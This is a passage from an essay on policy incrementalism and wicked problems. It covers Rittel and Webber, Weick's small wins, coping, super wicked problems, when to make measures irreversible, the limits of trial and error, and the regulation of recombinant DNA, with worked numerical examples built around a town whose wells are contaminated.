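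### Their objection to incrementalism

Rittel and Webber mentioned incrementalism when they discussed the idea that every wicked problem is a symptom of another. People can see street crime as a symptom of moral decay, lack of opportunity, poverty or even wealth. An analyst who removes one cause finds another behind it, and there is no natural level at which to stop. At higher levels, the problem becomes more general and harder to act on. But Rittel and Webber thought planners should tackle a problem at as high a level as possible, because they should not merely treat symptoms.

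Small steps usually start at a low level. Rittel and Webber argued that success there may make things worse by making the higher-level problem harder to deal with. They wrote that "marginal improvement does not guarantee overall improvement". In their example, an organisation computerises an administrative process. The work becomes cheaper and easier, but the new system is built around the existing structure, so changing that structure costs more. The staff who control the information also gain power, which they may use to resist later changes to their roles.

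In a hypothetical example, an office costs $100,000 a year to run. Reorganising it would cost $150,000 once and cut running costs to $60,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in just under four years. The managers instead computerise the old procedures, which cuts running costs to $80,000 a year. Reorganising would now save only $20,000 a year and cost $250,000, because the new system would have to be replaced, so it would take twelve and a half years to pay for itself. Computerising improved the office, but it has probably ended any chance of the larger improvement.

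This differs from the objection that a search by small steps can get stuck at a local best, because in Rittel and Webber's case the small step itself makes a better policy harder to reach. The town could face this problem if it fitted expensive filters to its wells. The solvent readings would fall, the council would be bound by a filter contract, and residents would put less pressure on anyone to find the leak.

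Rittel and Webber's argument has two weaknesses. They claimed only that low-level success may make things worse, and gave a single example, so they did not show that it usually does. Their advice to aim as high as possible is also hard to follow, because they say that no logical rule fixes the right level and that higher levels are harder to act on. For example, a council that treats the solvent in its water as a symptom of industrial capitalism will not have clean water soon.

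They did not offer a full alternative either. They proposed that planning should be a process of argument in which a picture of the problem and its solution emerges gradually as participants criticise one another's judgements. Daviter, however, cites a study by Duit and Löf of Swedish wildlife management reforms that gave decisions to local bodies and involved more of the people affected. The reforms failed to produce a shared definition of the problem, and the quality of deliberation got worse.

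### Small wins

The organisational theorist Karl Weick took a much more favourable view of working at a low level. In *Small Wins* (1984), he argued that people often define social problems on a scale that overwhelms their ability to act.

Weick's explanation relies on arousal, roughly how alert or tense a person is. According to the Yerkes-Dodson law in psychology, performance improves as arousal rises, then gets worse, and the best level of arousal is lower for difficult tasks. Weick cited research suggesting that highly aroused people notice fewer cues, fall back on whatever they learned first and treat new situations as if they were familiar. This seriously handicaps people who have no practised response and need to invent one, though it does little harm to a trained fire crew.

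Weick concluded that calling a problem serious helps when people already know what to do, and that calling it minor helps when they do not. Advocates who stress how vast a problem is may therefore paralyse the people they want to rouse, a cause of neglect missing from Kingdon's account. If Weick is right, advocates can sometimes reduce neglect before anyone finds a solution by picking out a part of the problem that somebody can deal with now.

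Weick called the result a "small win", meaning a concrete, complete and implemented outcome of moderate importance. In one of his examples, William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, set aside a mandate to clean up the whole environment. He found an obscure 80-year-old law that allowed action against cities over water pollution, and announced five lawsuits against major cities on the agency's first day. Air pollution was more visible, but the agency could make quick progress on water and build on it. Another example was Alcoholics Anonymous, which asks members to stay sober for the next 24 hours, although its goal is lifelong abstinence.

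A small win may attract allies, discourage opponents and reveal the next solvable problem. Weick did not expect the wins to form a neat sequence, and they may have in common only that they lead away from some deplorable condition. Each win is also a "miniature experiment" that shows where resistance and support lie. When campaigners tried to remove sexist terms from English, for instance, they found their opponents more scattered and less formidable than they had expected.

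Weick also argued that completed pieces survive interruptions, and illustrated this with a borrowed fable about counting a thousand sheets of paper. Someone who counts them one by one and loses track near the end may have to recount 999. If the sheets are in stacks of 100, the most there can be to recount is nine stacks and 99 loose sheets, or 108 items. If the counter also makes stacks of ten, it is nine hundreds, nine tens and nine single sheets, or 27. An election can similarly interrupt a policy, and a government that has finished several small projects will leave more behind than one that was halfway through a single large one.

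Lindblom favored small steps because officials could correct them, while Weick favored them because their gains would stay in place. Weick even claimed that small wins "cannot unravel". That is too strong, since a later government can drop a lawsuit or repeal a rule.

Weick's best quantitative evidence was Samuel Hollander's study of five DuPont rayon plants, which found that minor technical changes, such as introducing forklift trucks, accounted for over two thirds of the fall in production costs between 1929 and 1960. At one plant the cost of a pound of rayon fell from 53.51 cents to 17.55 cents in 22 years. But ten to fifteen years after a major change, the number of minor improvements had fallen close to zero. Weick suggested that small innovations may depend on earlier large ones, in which case a series of small wins would eventually need a big one to continue.

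The psychological argument is less secure. Weick acknowledged that support for some of the findings on arousal was mixed. He also acknowledged that a simpler explanation might be enough, that people who cannot cure cancer may just choose to work on something they can do. Weick also selected cases that succeeded, so they do not show how often small wins lead to anything larger.

### Small wins for wicked problems

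The Dutch public administration scholars Catrien Termeer and Art Dewulf applied the idea of small wins to wicked problems. Because these problems have no end point and no decisive test, ambitious policymakers never know whether they are doing well. If the standard is whether the problem has gone away, every policy fails. *A small wins framework to overcome the evaluation paradox of governing wicked problems* (Termeer and Dewulf, 2019) proposes judging progress in three steps instead. Evaluators first identify small wins and assess their value. They then analyse whether the right "propelling mechanisms" are at work, the processes by which small wins build up into a transformation. Finally, they feed the results back into policy so that new small wins follow.

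Termeer and Dewulf expected their framework to clash with hopes of dealing with wicked problems quickly, radically and comprehensively. Termeer was blunter in an interview about a new book on small steps, telling Resource (2026), the magazine of Wageningen University, that no transition is deep, system-wide and fast at once, although governments keep promising to complete one within four years.

Officials often object that the problem is too urgent for small steps, and some academics say Termeer should attack its roots. Termeer replies that stubborn problems are many-headed monsters that people have to tackle in small steps, and that those steps can have large effects if they are deep and somebody steers the process well. Termeer cites a group of Frisian farmers who formed an environmental cooperative in the 1990s to preserve their landscape. It grew into an association that cleared the way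 for similar schemes across the Netherlands, partly by winning subsidies.

The reply answers the academics better than it answers the officials. A small step can be a deep change, as when a farmer changes the whole way of keeping hens on one farm. But if a problem has a deadline, showing that fast, deep and system-wide change is impossible does not show that slower change will come in time.

Studies of small wins in practice give limited encouragement. Bours, Wanzenböck and Frenken, in *Small wins for grand challenges*, studied 17 regional initiatives for removing plastic pollution in the Netherlands and found that bottom-up mechanisms reinforced one another but were generally too weak to change existing practices, because policy support was limited. Institutional barriers were the hardest to overcome, and mechanisms that might have spread the results more widely were largely absent. *Small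 Wins in Practice*, which drew on interviews with participants in 16 urban food initiatives in nine European countries, did find signs of six propelling mechanisms. These suggest that the initiatives could contribute to larger change, but they are weaker evidence than the change itself would be.

### Coping as a goal

If nobody can solve wicked problems, governments need some other aim. Daviter distinguishes solving a problem from taming it and coping with it. Solving means dealing with the whole problem, usually by coordinating departments from the centre or bringing everyone affected into the decision. Taming means giving a manageable part of the problem to a body that already has the expertise. Coping means accepting that the problem will last and responding in several partial ways that officials keep revising.

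Daviter traces coping back to Braybrooke and Lindblom. Like disjointed incrementalism, coping involves a division of labour and focuses on ills rather than ideals. In Daviter's account, different bodies' policies may overlap or partly contradict one another, and governments judge a policy partly by how quickly and easily people detect and correct its errors.

A small step may be part of either taming or coping, and only the reasoning behind it shows which. If the council defines its solvent as a filtration problem, hands it to the water department and asks for a yearly report on filters, it has tamed the problem. If it fits the same filters while the health officer, the engineers and the factory inspector keep pursuing different explanations, it is coping. Taming is quicker and easier to manage, but it commits the council to one explanation before anyone knows what is wrong. Daviter's example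 is treating drug use as a matter for the police alone. Arrests and prison numbers then rise, which shows little about drug use and may cause new harm.

In *Forty years of wicked problems literature*, the policy scholar Brian Head (2019) similarly worries that when governments break complex problems into projects to allocate responsibility, as they tend to do, they may lose sight of the wider problem. The same risk applies to Weick's advice. Turning a vast problem into a "mere problem" helps people to act, but somebody still has to keep the larger problem in mind.

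Daviter warns that coping may be a poor choice when a mistake could have irreversible consequences, and that it works less well on problems that officials cannot divide, such as some in urban planning. Coping also depends on noticing errors, and Daviter cites Metlay and Sarewitz, who doubt that it works for wicked problems at all, because the gap between expected and actual results may never be easy enough to see. The alternatives have weaknesses too. After the terrorist attacks of 2001, the US government brought much of its crisis management into a single Department of Homeland Security. According to studies that Daviter reviews, the focus on terrorism drew resources away from other work and left the country less prepared for other emergencies.

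### Super wicked problems

Some problems get worse while governments cope with them. In *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012) used climate change to define "super wicked" problems, which have four features beyond those of wicked problems.

Time to limit climate change is running out. Supporters of universal health care in the United States lost in 1993 and could try again under President Obama, but climate advocates may have no second chance, because the damage builds up while they regroup and cannot be negotiated away. Levin and colleagues mention a 2006 estimate that the world had roughly ten years to bring emissions to a peak. Those years have passed, and emissions have since reached new highs.

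The people trying to stop climate change also contribute to it. Campaigners heat their homes and drive cars like everyone else, and in the United States homes produced about 17% of carbon dioxide emissions and passenger vehicles about 20%, according to the figures Levin and colleagues had. No central authority has the power to act for the whole world.

Finally, people and governments discount the future irrationally. A smoker knows the risks and still prefers a cigarette now to better health later. Similarly, a government may sincerely promise to cut emissions in ten years, then find the costs just as unwelcome when the date arrives and put off the cuts again.

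Levin and colleagues based their remedy on this comparison. A smoker who expects to weaken on Thursday can pay a friend on Monday to hide the cigarettes. They wanted governments to likewise adopt measures that "constrain our future selves". For any proposed measure, they asked what would make it hard to reverse immediately, what would strengthen its support over time, and what would bring more people under it.

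Levin and colleagues argued that a single sweeping policy usually fails to win enough support, or causes such a shock when it takes effect that people do not comply. They also thought little of "classic incremental" change, in which small changes go back and forth. They recommended "progressive incrementalism", in which small steps build on one another in the same direction, in effect to stop Lindblom's small steps from cancelling one another out.

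Their historical evidence includes a US decision in the 1930s to exempt prepaid hospital plans from tax. Blue Cross membership rose from 600,000 in 1937 to about 6 million in 1940 and over 15 million in 1945. Employers, hospitals and doctors learned to work with private insurance, colleges trained people to administer it, and millions of members had benefits to defend. Each of these developments made a universal public system harder to introduce. A minor tax rule had started a very large change, but not the one that reformers who favored public insurance wanted.

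British Columbia's carbon tax was a more deliberate example. The Canadian province introduced it in July 2008 at 10 dollars a tonne, to rise by 5 dollars a year. It used the revenue to cut other taxes, which pleased business, and shared some with towns and school boards that had committed to carbon neutrality, so they would lose money if a later government abolished the tax. The province nonetheless ended the tax for consumers in April 2025, after nearly seventeen years.

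In Germany, guaranteed payments for renewable electricity gave early investors in wind power a profit and a reason to support stronger policy later. The government also funded research on various turbine designs. California's early wind subsidies supported cheap turbines that worked badly, which strengthened the belief that renewable energy was unreliable. Levin and colleagues therefore warned against measures that lock in low standards or back a losing technology. They also admitted that most self-reinforcing processes start by accident and are as likely to make a super wicked problem worse as to solve it.

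### When to make a step hard to undo

The advice to make measures "sticky" contradicts Lindblom, who wanted officials to be able to correct their mistakes. It also relies on the process that Rittel and Webber warned about. The computer system they described created a group of people with an interest in keeping it, and British Columbia's tax gave school boards a similar interest. Whether a measure should be sticky depends on how good it is and on what a later government would do with the freedom to change it.

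Locking in a measure preserves an expected benefit of *p* × *r* × *G*, where *p* is the probability that the measure is good, *r* is the probability that a later government would repeal it even if it were good, and *G* is the good it would do after the date of repeal. Locking it in also creates an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *d* × *L*, where *d* is the probability that a later government would notice that a bad measure was bad and withdraw it, and *L* is the harm that withdrawal would prevent. It makes sense to lock the measure in when the expected benefit is larger than the expected harm.

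Supporters of a measure to cut emissions may be 90% sure that it is worth having, and think there is an even chance that a later government will drop it. If there is also an even chance that a government would spot and withdraw a bad measure, and *G* and *L* are equal, the expected gain from locking the measure in is 0.45*G* and the expected loss is 0.05*G*. The town, however, might be considering a new chemical treatment for its water that has only a 50% chance of doing more good than harm. Councils rarely abandon a treatment that works, so *r* might be 10%, and monthly tests would give an 80% chance of catching one that does not. The expected gain from locking the treatment in would then be 0.05*G* and the expected loss 0.4*G*, so the council should keep it easy to stop.

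It is therefore best to make a measure hard to undo when people are confident about the direction of policy and mainly fear backsliding, and to keep it reversible when they do not know whether it will help. Officials facing a problem without a known solution usually will not know, at least at first. But reversibility helps only if somebody can tell that the measure has failed. If nobody is checking, *d* is close to zero, and the power to withdraw a bad measure will go unused.

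Governments can also combine the two by fixing one part of a policy and leaving another open. Levin and colleagues note that officials can change a policy's technical settings more easily than its instruments, and its instruments more easily than its broad goals. Just before California adopted its system of tradable emission permits, it drafted a plan for adjusting the rules if they had unexpected harmful effects. The town could write monthly water tests into a by-law and set aside money for them, but review its choice of treatment each year.

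### Does the label cover too much?

A category that includes street crime, tax rates and the climate may be too broad to be useful. Rittel and Webber applied it to nearly all public policy, and Levin and colleagues write that wicked problems "arguably describe most policy problems", which is partly why they wanted a narrower class. Rittel and Webber also gave no rule for deciding how many of the ten properties a problem must have, or how strongly it must have them. The category could therefore include few problems or a great many, depending on whether a reader requires all ten properties or only two or three.

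The solvent in the town's water is hard to classify as either wicked or tame. Residents may disagree about whether the factory is the problem, but a laboratory can test the water, and the council can stop most treatments that fail. A single label would hide either the dispute about the factory or the parts of the problem that engineers can solve.

Head objects to the sharp division between tame and wicked problems, and would place problems on a continuum or sort them into several types. Treating wicked problems as a special category has also cut their study off from other research on how governments define problems, design policies and carry them out. Daviter would likewise replace the single category with separate dimensions of wickedness. Drug abuse, forced migration and food safety are complex and have many causes, but officials can work on parts of them separately, which they often cannot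 do with the urban planning problems Rittel and Webber had in mind.

The breadth of the label also matters for the two predictions. If nearly every policy problem is wicked, evidence that governments take small steps on wicked problems is not evidence about, in particular, problems that nobody knows how to solve. It is more useful to ask which of the properties a problem such as street crime or AI alignment has. The properties that matter most for small steps are whether people can detect a failed attempt, whether they can undo it, and whether a partial success would make the rest of the problem harder to treat.

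## When trial and error works

Small steps are useful to officials who can learn from them. Critics of incrementalism have mostly accepted that people learn from mistakes, and have pointed to problems on which officials cannot learn, or learn too late. The case for small steps has four premises:

- Officials can undo a step, along with its effects.
- The results of a step show in time to guide the next one.
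- People can survive an error.
- The problem changes no faster than policy does.

Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. The town with solvent in its wells could stop a new water treatment on any day, but if the treatment caused liver disease only after twenty years, nobody would know to stop it before then. If the council stored chlorine gas beside the school, a leak would reveal the mistake within minutes, but the children would already be breathing the gas.

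### Steps that are hard to undo

Rittel and Webber thought that every response to a wicked problem leaves lasting traces, and some environmental mistakes do have lasting effects. In *Averting Catastrophe* (1988), Morone and Woodhouse studied how the United States had dealt with toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, damage to the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. Both had worked for Lindblom at Yale and shared his view that nobody can decide complex questions well without trial and error. But they noted that a contaminated aquifer can take centuries to recover and that extinction is permanent.

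Policies get harder to undo as people come to depend on them. In *The social control of technology*, David Collingridge (1980) described the same pattern in technologies and called it the "dilemma of control". In his account, nobody can predict a technology's social effects early in its development, when changing it would be easy. By the time the effects are apparent, the economy often depends on the technology too heavily for anyone to control it easily. For example, a town could easily have kept out its first few private cars, but it had no reason to. Once it has built suburbs around them, the congestion is obvious but much harder to reduce.

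*Social Control of Technological Risks* similarly argues that to control a risk, regulators need to know which intervention would reduce it and have the technical skill, legal authority and political support to carry it out. Because the conditions that favour knowledge often work against control, an official who waits for clear results may lose the chance to reverse the step. Collingridge advised choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply and quickly once they discover a mistake, as he did not think better forecasting would solve this problem.

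### Results that come late or not at all

In *Political Theory and Public Policy* (1982), the political theorist Robert Goodin objected to Lindblom's method because some effects of a policy take a long time to appear. An official who goes by early results may keep a harmful policy or drop a good one. To know whether to trust those results, the official needs some theory of how long the effects take to appear, but Lindblom hoped officials could mostly do without theory.

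American farmers' use of pesticides, which Morone and Woodhouse traced from the 1860s onwards, produced some results quickly and others slowly. Beekeepers noticed dying bees soon after farmers began spraying inorganic pesticides in the 1870s. Entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in netting, sprayed the tree as usual and found that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s, government advisers were telling farmers to spray only after the blossom was over, and orchardists, who needed the bees, quickly did so.

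Farmers also suspected almost at once that the sprays would damage the soil. A few early tests correctly raised concern, but more reassuring tests got more publicity, and everyone could see the larger harvests. Arsenic kept building up. By the 1920s some orchard soils contained 600 parts per million, more than forty times the natural level, and growers had trouble keeping young trees alive. Farmers had kept spraying because they judged by immediate results, as Goodin's argument would predict.

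Morone and Woodhouse concluded that trial and error had worked better for pesticides than they expected. Delays slowed the learning but did not prevent it. In 1970, residues of DDT and similar persistent pesticides in American food came uncomfortably close to the official limit. By the 1980s, people's expected intake of malathion, a less persistent replacement, was under 1% of its limit. Whether the harm done during the delay was acceptable is a separate question, since persuasive evidence against DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer. Morone and Woodhouse also doubted that trial and error could handle the more than 60,000 chemicals then in commercial use, because nobody could watch them all for signs of harm.

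Policymakers may also learn nothing from a step because it is too small. Schulman (1975), in *Nonincremental Policy Making*, argued that some policies are indivisible, with the American crewed space programme as the main case. A government that halves its spending on school meals can still feed about half the children, but one that halves its spending on a moon landing may not land anyone. Such policies fail without a minimum of money, staff and political commitment.

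A small trial may therefore fail because the idea is wrong or because the trial applied too little of it, and the failure alone does not show which. For example, if each measles case would infect 15 other people in an unprotected population, a town has to immunise more than 93% of its people (1 − 1/15) to stop the disease from spreading. A town that immunised half would protect those people but still have epidemics, and its council might wrongly conclude that vaccination cannot stop outbreaks.

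Schulman's objection has less force for problems without a known solution. Engineers in the 1960s had a fairly good idea of what a moon landing would take. When nobody knows what would work, nobody knows whether there is a threshold or where it lies, and a government that commits to a vast programme may only fail on a larger scale. Small trials can still help by showing which approaches deserve a large effort.

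Lustick (1980), in *Explaining the Variable Utility of Disjointed Incrementalism*, challenged a broader idea in organisation theory, that decentralised decisions and small steps are the rational response to complexity. Lustick set out four conditions under which this approach is less useful for coping with uncertainty. If that is right, officials have to look at what kind of complexity a problem involves before they can justify small steps.

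Even timely results may have no effect if the people who notice an error can't make anyone correct it. According to Pal's *Assessing incrementalism*, Lustick thought incrementalism less likely where one group has disproportionate control over decisions. In 1974, the US Environmental Protection Agency approved the pesticide leptophos for lettuce and tomatoes, despite evidence that it caused nervous disorders. Morone and Woodhouse report that the agency quickly withdrew its approval after workers at a factory making leptophos in Bayport, Texas, developed severe nervous disorders and the press publicised them. The publicity put the agency under pressure to act on the earlier evidence.

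### Errors that people cannot survive

The country survived the leptophos mistake, though it seriously harmed some workers. Lindblom's argument requires only that the country survive its mistakes, so a government that adopts it should be clear about whom it is exposing to them.

Trial and error fails when the first serious error is a catastrophe. Morone and Woodhouse gave nuclear reactors as an example. A 1975 study for the Atomic Energy Commission, directed by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, estimated that the worst plausible accident would kill 3,300 people soon afterward and another 1,500 later from cancer. It put the chance of such an accident at one in a billion per reactor per year. The American Physical Society and others replied that the uncertainties were large and that an accident could be considerably more likely or more harmful, and experts were still arguing about the risk in 1985.

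Years of safe operation could not settle the argument over how likely a severe accident was. Suppose 100 reactors run for twenty years without one. That record is almost certain if the chance of a severe accident is one in a billion per reactor per year, but it still has a probability of about 82% if the chance is one in 10,000. Regulators who learned only from accidents would not find out which figure was closer until one happened.

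The same difficulty affects Morone and Woodhouse's premise that the United States had avoided civilian technological catastrophes. They acknowledged that the country might have been lucky, or that some of the harm might not yet have appeared. Lowrance's review, *And Grappling With Its Risks*, set the book beside the Bhopal chemical leak of 1984, the Chernobyl reactor accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The Bhopal leak alone killed several thousand people. It happened in India, outside the scope of Morone and Woodhouse's study, but the plant belonged to Union Carbide, an American company.

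### Problems that change faster than policy

The political scientist Yehezkel Dror argued in 1964 that Lindblom's method works only under three conditions. Present policies must be broadly satisfactory, so that small improvements are enough, and both the problem and the means of dealing with it must stay much the same. If either changes much, the record of past steps, which Lindblom's method relies on, is no longer a good guide.

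Dror's conditions are hard to meet when nobody knows how to solve the problem. Present policies may not be working at all, and slightly altered versions probably won't work either. The means may also change suddenly, because a discovery that solves the problem will make most earlier policies irrelevant. But these difficulties do not show that a comprehensive plan would do better, since a plan that officials draw up before the discovery will be just as out of date as their small steps.

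Rapid change is a more serious objection when it makes a failing policy look successful. Suppose the amount of contaminated water under the town doubles every six months, and the council increases its filtering capacity by 20% every quarter, starting with ten times the capacity it needs. Each year the contamination grows fourfold and the capacity only about twofold (1.2^4 ≈ 2.07), so the margin shrinks by nearly half. The filters would fall behind after about three and a half years, but the council would find clean tap water at every annual review in the first three.

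Lindblom could reply that the council should expand capacity more often. If it added 20% every month, capacity would grow almost ninefold in a year and stay ahead of the contamination. This works as long as builders can install filters that quickly and the council knows how fast the contamination is growing. If the council checks only whether today's water is clean, it will not know that it needs to speed up.

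### Looking more widely and testing more safely

In 1967 the sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed a compromise he called "mixed scanning". He compared the choice of methods to watching the weather by satellite. An observer who inspected the whole sky in detail would have far too much to analyse, while one who looked only where storms had formed recently would miss storms elsewhere. Etzioni suggested using a wide-angle camera that shows little detail and a second camera to examine whatever looks important.

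In Etzioni's "mixed scanning" approach, officials make occasional fundamental decisions after a broad but shallow look at the options, and incremental ones in between. He pointed out that US defence spending rose from about 5% of national output in 1950 to about 10% in 1951, and then stayed near that level for years. The later changes were small, but they followed from the large decision to fight in Korea, which researchers would miss if they counted only the yearly changes.

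Pal observes that if incrementalism is always a mixture of this sort, it differs little from the rational method. Etzioni also did not specify how often officials should look more widely. Still, a broad look is well suited to checking the premises. Even without finding a solution, it may reveal, while the council is comparing filters, that the contamination is growing or that a rare accident would be disastrous.

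Pal cites a 1992 attempt by Andrew Weiss and Edward Woodhouse to rebut the main criticisms of incrementalism: that it lacks goals, favours the status quo, suits only a limited range of problems and is hostile to analysis. They questioned whether these criticisms were valid, but also wanted to change the subject, because scholars had spent decades arguing about whether incrementalism was good or bad and had never made a sustained effort to explain how officials could get better at it.

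Morone and Woodhouse had already offered part of such an explanation. They expected to find that the United States had botched the regulation of risky technologies, but instead found that regulators used a set of sensible strategies, though unevenly. Regulators limited the damage an accident could do, assumed the worst when they were uncertain, tested for harm in advance, set priorities among risks too numerous to treat equally, and learned from experience.

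These strategies can create the conditions that trial and error needs. Limiting the damage makes errors survivable, testing in advance produces results sooner, and caution keeps an activity from spreading faster than knowledge about it. A regulator who uses them still learns by trial and error, but from trials designed to be safer. The drawback is that the first step may have to be large.

### Recombinant DNA

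Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. Morone and Woodhouse called its regulation their most definitive case. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, proposed to put DNA from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in animals, into a common human gut bacterium. Colleagues asked what would happen if the altered bacteria infected a laboratory worker and then spread. Nobody knew, and Berg cancelled the experiment.

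In July 1974 a committee of scientists publicly recommended putting off the recombinant DNA experiments that seemed most hazardous until people understood the risks better, and researchers voluntarily complied. In February 1975 an international conference at Asilomar, California, agreed to continue the pause on the riskiest work and to do the rest under safety guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued detailed rules in June 1976.

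The rules prohibited six types of experiment:

- growing more than ten litres of culture
- deliberately releasing altered organisms into the environment
- using DNA from certain disease-causing organisms
- using DNA that codes for toxins harmful to vertebrates
- creating certain plant diseases
- transferring drug resistance to organisms that cause disease

The NIH could make exceptions for experimenters who showed that their precautions were sufficient. It sorted all other experiments by their potential hazard and required stricter containment for the more dangerous ones. The strictest level required air locks, shower rooms and systems for decontaminating air. Scientists doing the more dangerous work also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would do little harm.

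Researchers then tested whether the precautions were necessary. They wanted to know whether an organism could escape and establish itself in people or the environment, whether it could pass its new DNA to other organisms, and whether that DNA would make it dangerous. In at least four sets of studies, volunteers swallowed up to ten billion of the standard laboratory bacteria, and all the bacteria died within days. In another study, researchers periodically tested the stools of 64 laboratory workers for two years and never found the strain, although the workers had taken only standard precautions.

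The NIH relaxed the rules in 1978, 1980, 1981 and 1982, each time allowing more experiments with less containment. It considered abolishing them in 1982 but decided not to. Congress had come close to creating a new regulator, with sixteen bills in 1977 alone, but none reached the floor. By the time Morone and Woodhouse wrote, scientists had carried out thousands of experiments without any known harm to health.

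Regulators of recombinant DNA research reversed the order that Lindblom recommended. They began with a drastic step, stopping the most worrying experiments, and then relaxed the restrictions in small steps as evidence came in. The pause kept the research from getting ahead of the rules, and it was easy to lift. Regulators could limit the consequences of an accident and test the experts' risk estimates by experiment. Morone and Woodhouse point out that both were harder for nuclear reactors, which helps explain why scientists came to agree about recombinant DNA but kept arguing about reactors.

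The organisms turned out to be much less dangerous than some scientists had feared, so the case does not show that the containment would have held against a serious hazard. Critics also suspected that scientists had closed ranks once they faced outside regulation, and the NIH both funded and regulated the research. Morone and Woodhouse thought self-interest probably played some part but could not explain the whole outcome, because experts disputed nuclear safety vigorously even though the Atomic Energy Commission had a similar double role.

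The strict 1976 rules also had drawbacks. They lacked a clear procedure for revision, so proposals to change them could look like proposals to break them. The delay to research was probably no more than two or three years. In a March 1977 television interview recounted in Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute, Berg said that the pause had been right at the time but would not say whether he would do it again.

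### The value of keeping options open

Economists can calculate when it is worth waiting for better information. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that people should be more reluctant to make an irreversible choice if they expect to learn more later. In their example, a developer deciding whether to build on a natural area or preserve it will build too readily if he compares only the average benefits, because building removes the chance to use whatever people discover next. Arrow and Fisher called the value of that chance "quasi-option value".

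Suppose there is a 40% chance that a problem is severe, in which case it will cost 100. A full programme costs 30 and prevents the loss. A small step costs 2 and shows whether the programme is needed. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 40, and starting the programme now costs 30. Taking the small step first costs 2 for certain, plus 30 in the 40% of cases where the programme turns out to be necessary:

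2 + 0.4 × 30 = 14

The small step wins easily because it saves the cost of the programme 60% of the time. But this assumes that it always reveals a severe problem in time. Let *f* be the probability that it fails to do so. Then the government loses 100 in those cases instead of spending 30, and the expected cost becomes:

2 + 0.4 × [(1 − *f*) × 30 + *f* × 100] = 14 + 28*f*

This is more than 30 when *f* is above about 0.57, so a government facing a loss of 100 can do better with a fairly unreliable test than by acting at once.

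If the loss is 1,000, the expected cost of the small step becomes 14 + 388*f*, and acting at once is better once *f* exceeds about 0.04. The table shows how quickly the small step's advantage disappears.

| Choice | Expected cost if the loss is 100 | Expected cost if the loss is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | 400 |
| Start the full programme now | 30 | 30 |
| Small step that always works | 14 | 14 |
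| Small step that fails half the time | 28 | 208 |

The small step can fail because the test misses the problem, because its results arrive too late, or because officials see the results and do nothing. A council that routinely ignores its water tests therefore has a high *f*, even if the tests are excellent.

The example also assumes that a programme is available to buy. For a problem without a known solution, the large option may be to stop the activity that causes it, and the 30 is then what people give up by stopping. Unlike a cure, a pause can often be lifted if the activity turns out to be safe.

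Suppose stopping for good costs 30, of which 5 falls in the period while the test is running. If the government paused the activity, ran the test, and resumed if the result was good, the expected cost would be 2 + 5 + 0.4 × 25 = 17. That is 3 more than testing while the activity continues, but the results cannot come too late. If lateness is the only way the test can fail, pausing is better once the chance of a late result exceeds about 11% for a loss of 100, or about 0.8% for a loss of 1,000. This is roughly the reasoning behind the pause on recombinant DNA.

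The calculation leaves out the fact that a pause prevents the loss only if everyone who could cause it stops, and that some activities are hard to restart after their staff have left. The probabilities are also guesses, and may be bad ones when the problem is poorly understood. The calculation doesn't always favour caution either. With a loss of 100 and a reliable test, a government that insisted on the full programme would spend more than twice what it needed to. Regulators who demand proof of safety before any trial also give up what they would have learned from it.

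### Models and experiments

Lindblom and his critics argued mostly with examples, and both sides could find plenty. In *A Model of Muddling Through*, Bendor (1995) built a formal model to find out which of Lindblom's claims follow from his assumptions. The model covered repeated attempts, several decision-makers and searching near current policy, three parts of the method that Bendor later found thriving in applied fields.

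Bendor found that repeated attempts and multiple decision-makers help if policy areas don't conflict, or if they conflict only in certain ways. Under other realistic kinds of conflict, even these less controversial claims are wrong. For example, suppose a town's water and pipe departments take turns making changes. Each change by the water department improves the water by 3 points but corrodes the pipes, worsening them by 4. Each response by the pipe department improves the pipes by 3 points but worsens the water by 4. Each round leaves both the water and the pipes a point worse, so after ten rounds both are ten points worse, although each department improved its own results at every step.

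Bendor found that the argument for searching near current policy was weaker still, failing in many plausible situations. One reason to doubt it is that bold experiments become more attractive when failures can be rejected. Suppose a small change to the treatment is equally likely to improve or worsen the water by 1 point, and a bold change is equally likely to improve or worsen it by 10. If the council can test each change on a sample and discard the failures without loss, the small change is worth 0.5 points on average and the bold one 5. If it has to keep whatever it tries, both average zero, and the bold change could do ten times as much harm. Lindblom's point that officials can correct their errors therefore supports bold steps too, provided the correction comes before much damage is done.

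A later simulation study, *Dealing with complexity* (2015), is more favourable to gradual methods. It examines how much of a system a problem-solver should consider at once. Widening the search in smaller steps could produce a distinctly better final result, and larger additions did no harm if they came early. This finding concerns how much of a problem to take on at a time, not how far to depart from existing policy. It suggests that the council might deal first with the wells, then with the pipes and the factory, and could still make large changes to each.

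Neither study involved real people. Knott, Miller and Verkuilen (2003), in *Adaptive incrementalism and complexity*, designed a laboratory game based on a Cournot duopoly, a standard economic model in which two firms each decide how much to produce and the price falls as their total output rises. The game resembles an example of incremental adjustment that Lindblom gave in 1965. The players knew about each other's decisions only from their past dealings. Knott and colleagues varied the risk of making a bad decision and the strategic uncertainty of a course of action, hoping to produce incremental behaviour and understand it better.

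A duopoly example shows why small steps might appeal to firms. Suppose two firms produce at no cost and the price is 120 minus their total output. If both make 40 units, the price is 40 and each earns 1,600. Both would earn 1,800 by making only 30, but a firm that cuts to 30 alone earns 1,500. If it cuts to 35 instead, it earns 1,575. It therefore risks only 25, instead of 100, to find out whether the other firm will follow. If the other firm also cuts to 35, each earns 1,750, and they can try cutting further.

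Such a game offers good conditions for learning because results come back every round, a bad decision does a player little harm, and the rules stay the same. The experiment can therefore help explain how people adjust to one another when most of the premises hold, but not how they behave when a mistake is permanent or takes twenty years to show.

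## How to tell a small step from a gesture or from neglect

Suppose the town's council, two years after finding solvent in its wells, has published a leaflet, set up a working group and paid a laboratory a small sum. Councillors say they are proceeding carefully, and residents say the council has done nothing. A researcher could record this as incrementalism because the measures are small, as neglect because the water is no cleaner, or as a gesture. Researchers need a way to choose between these descriptions before they can compare the two predictions.

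### What counts as inaction

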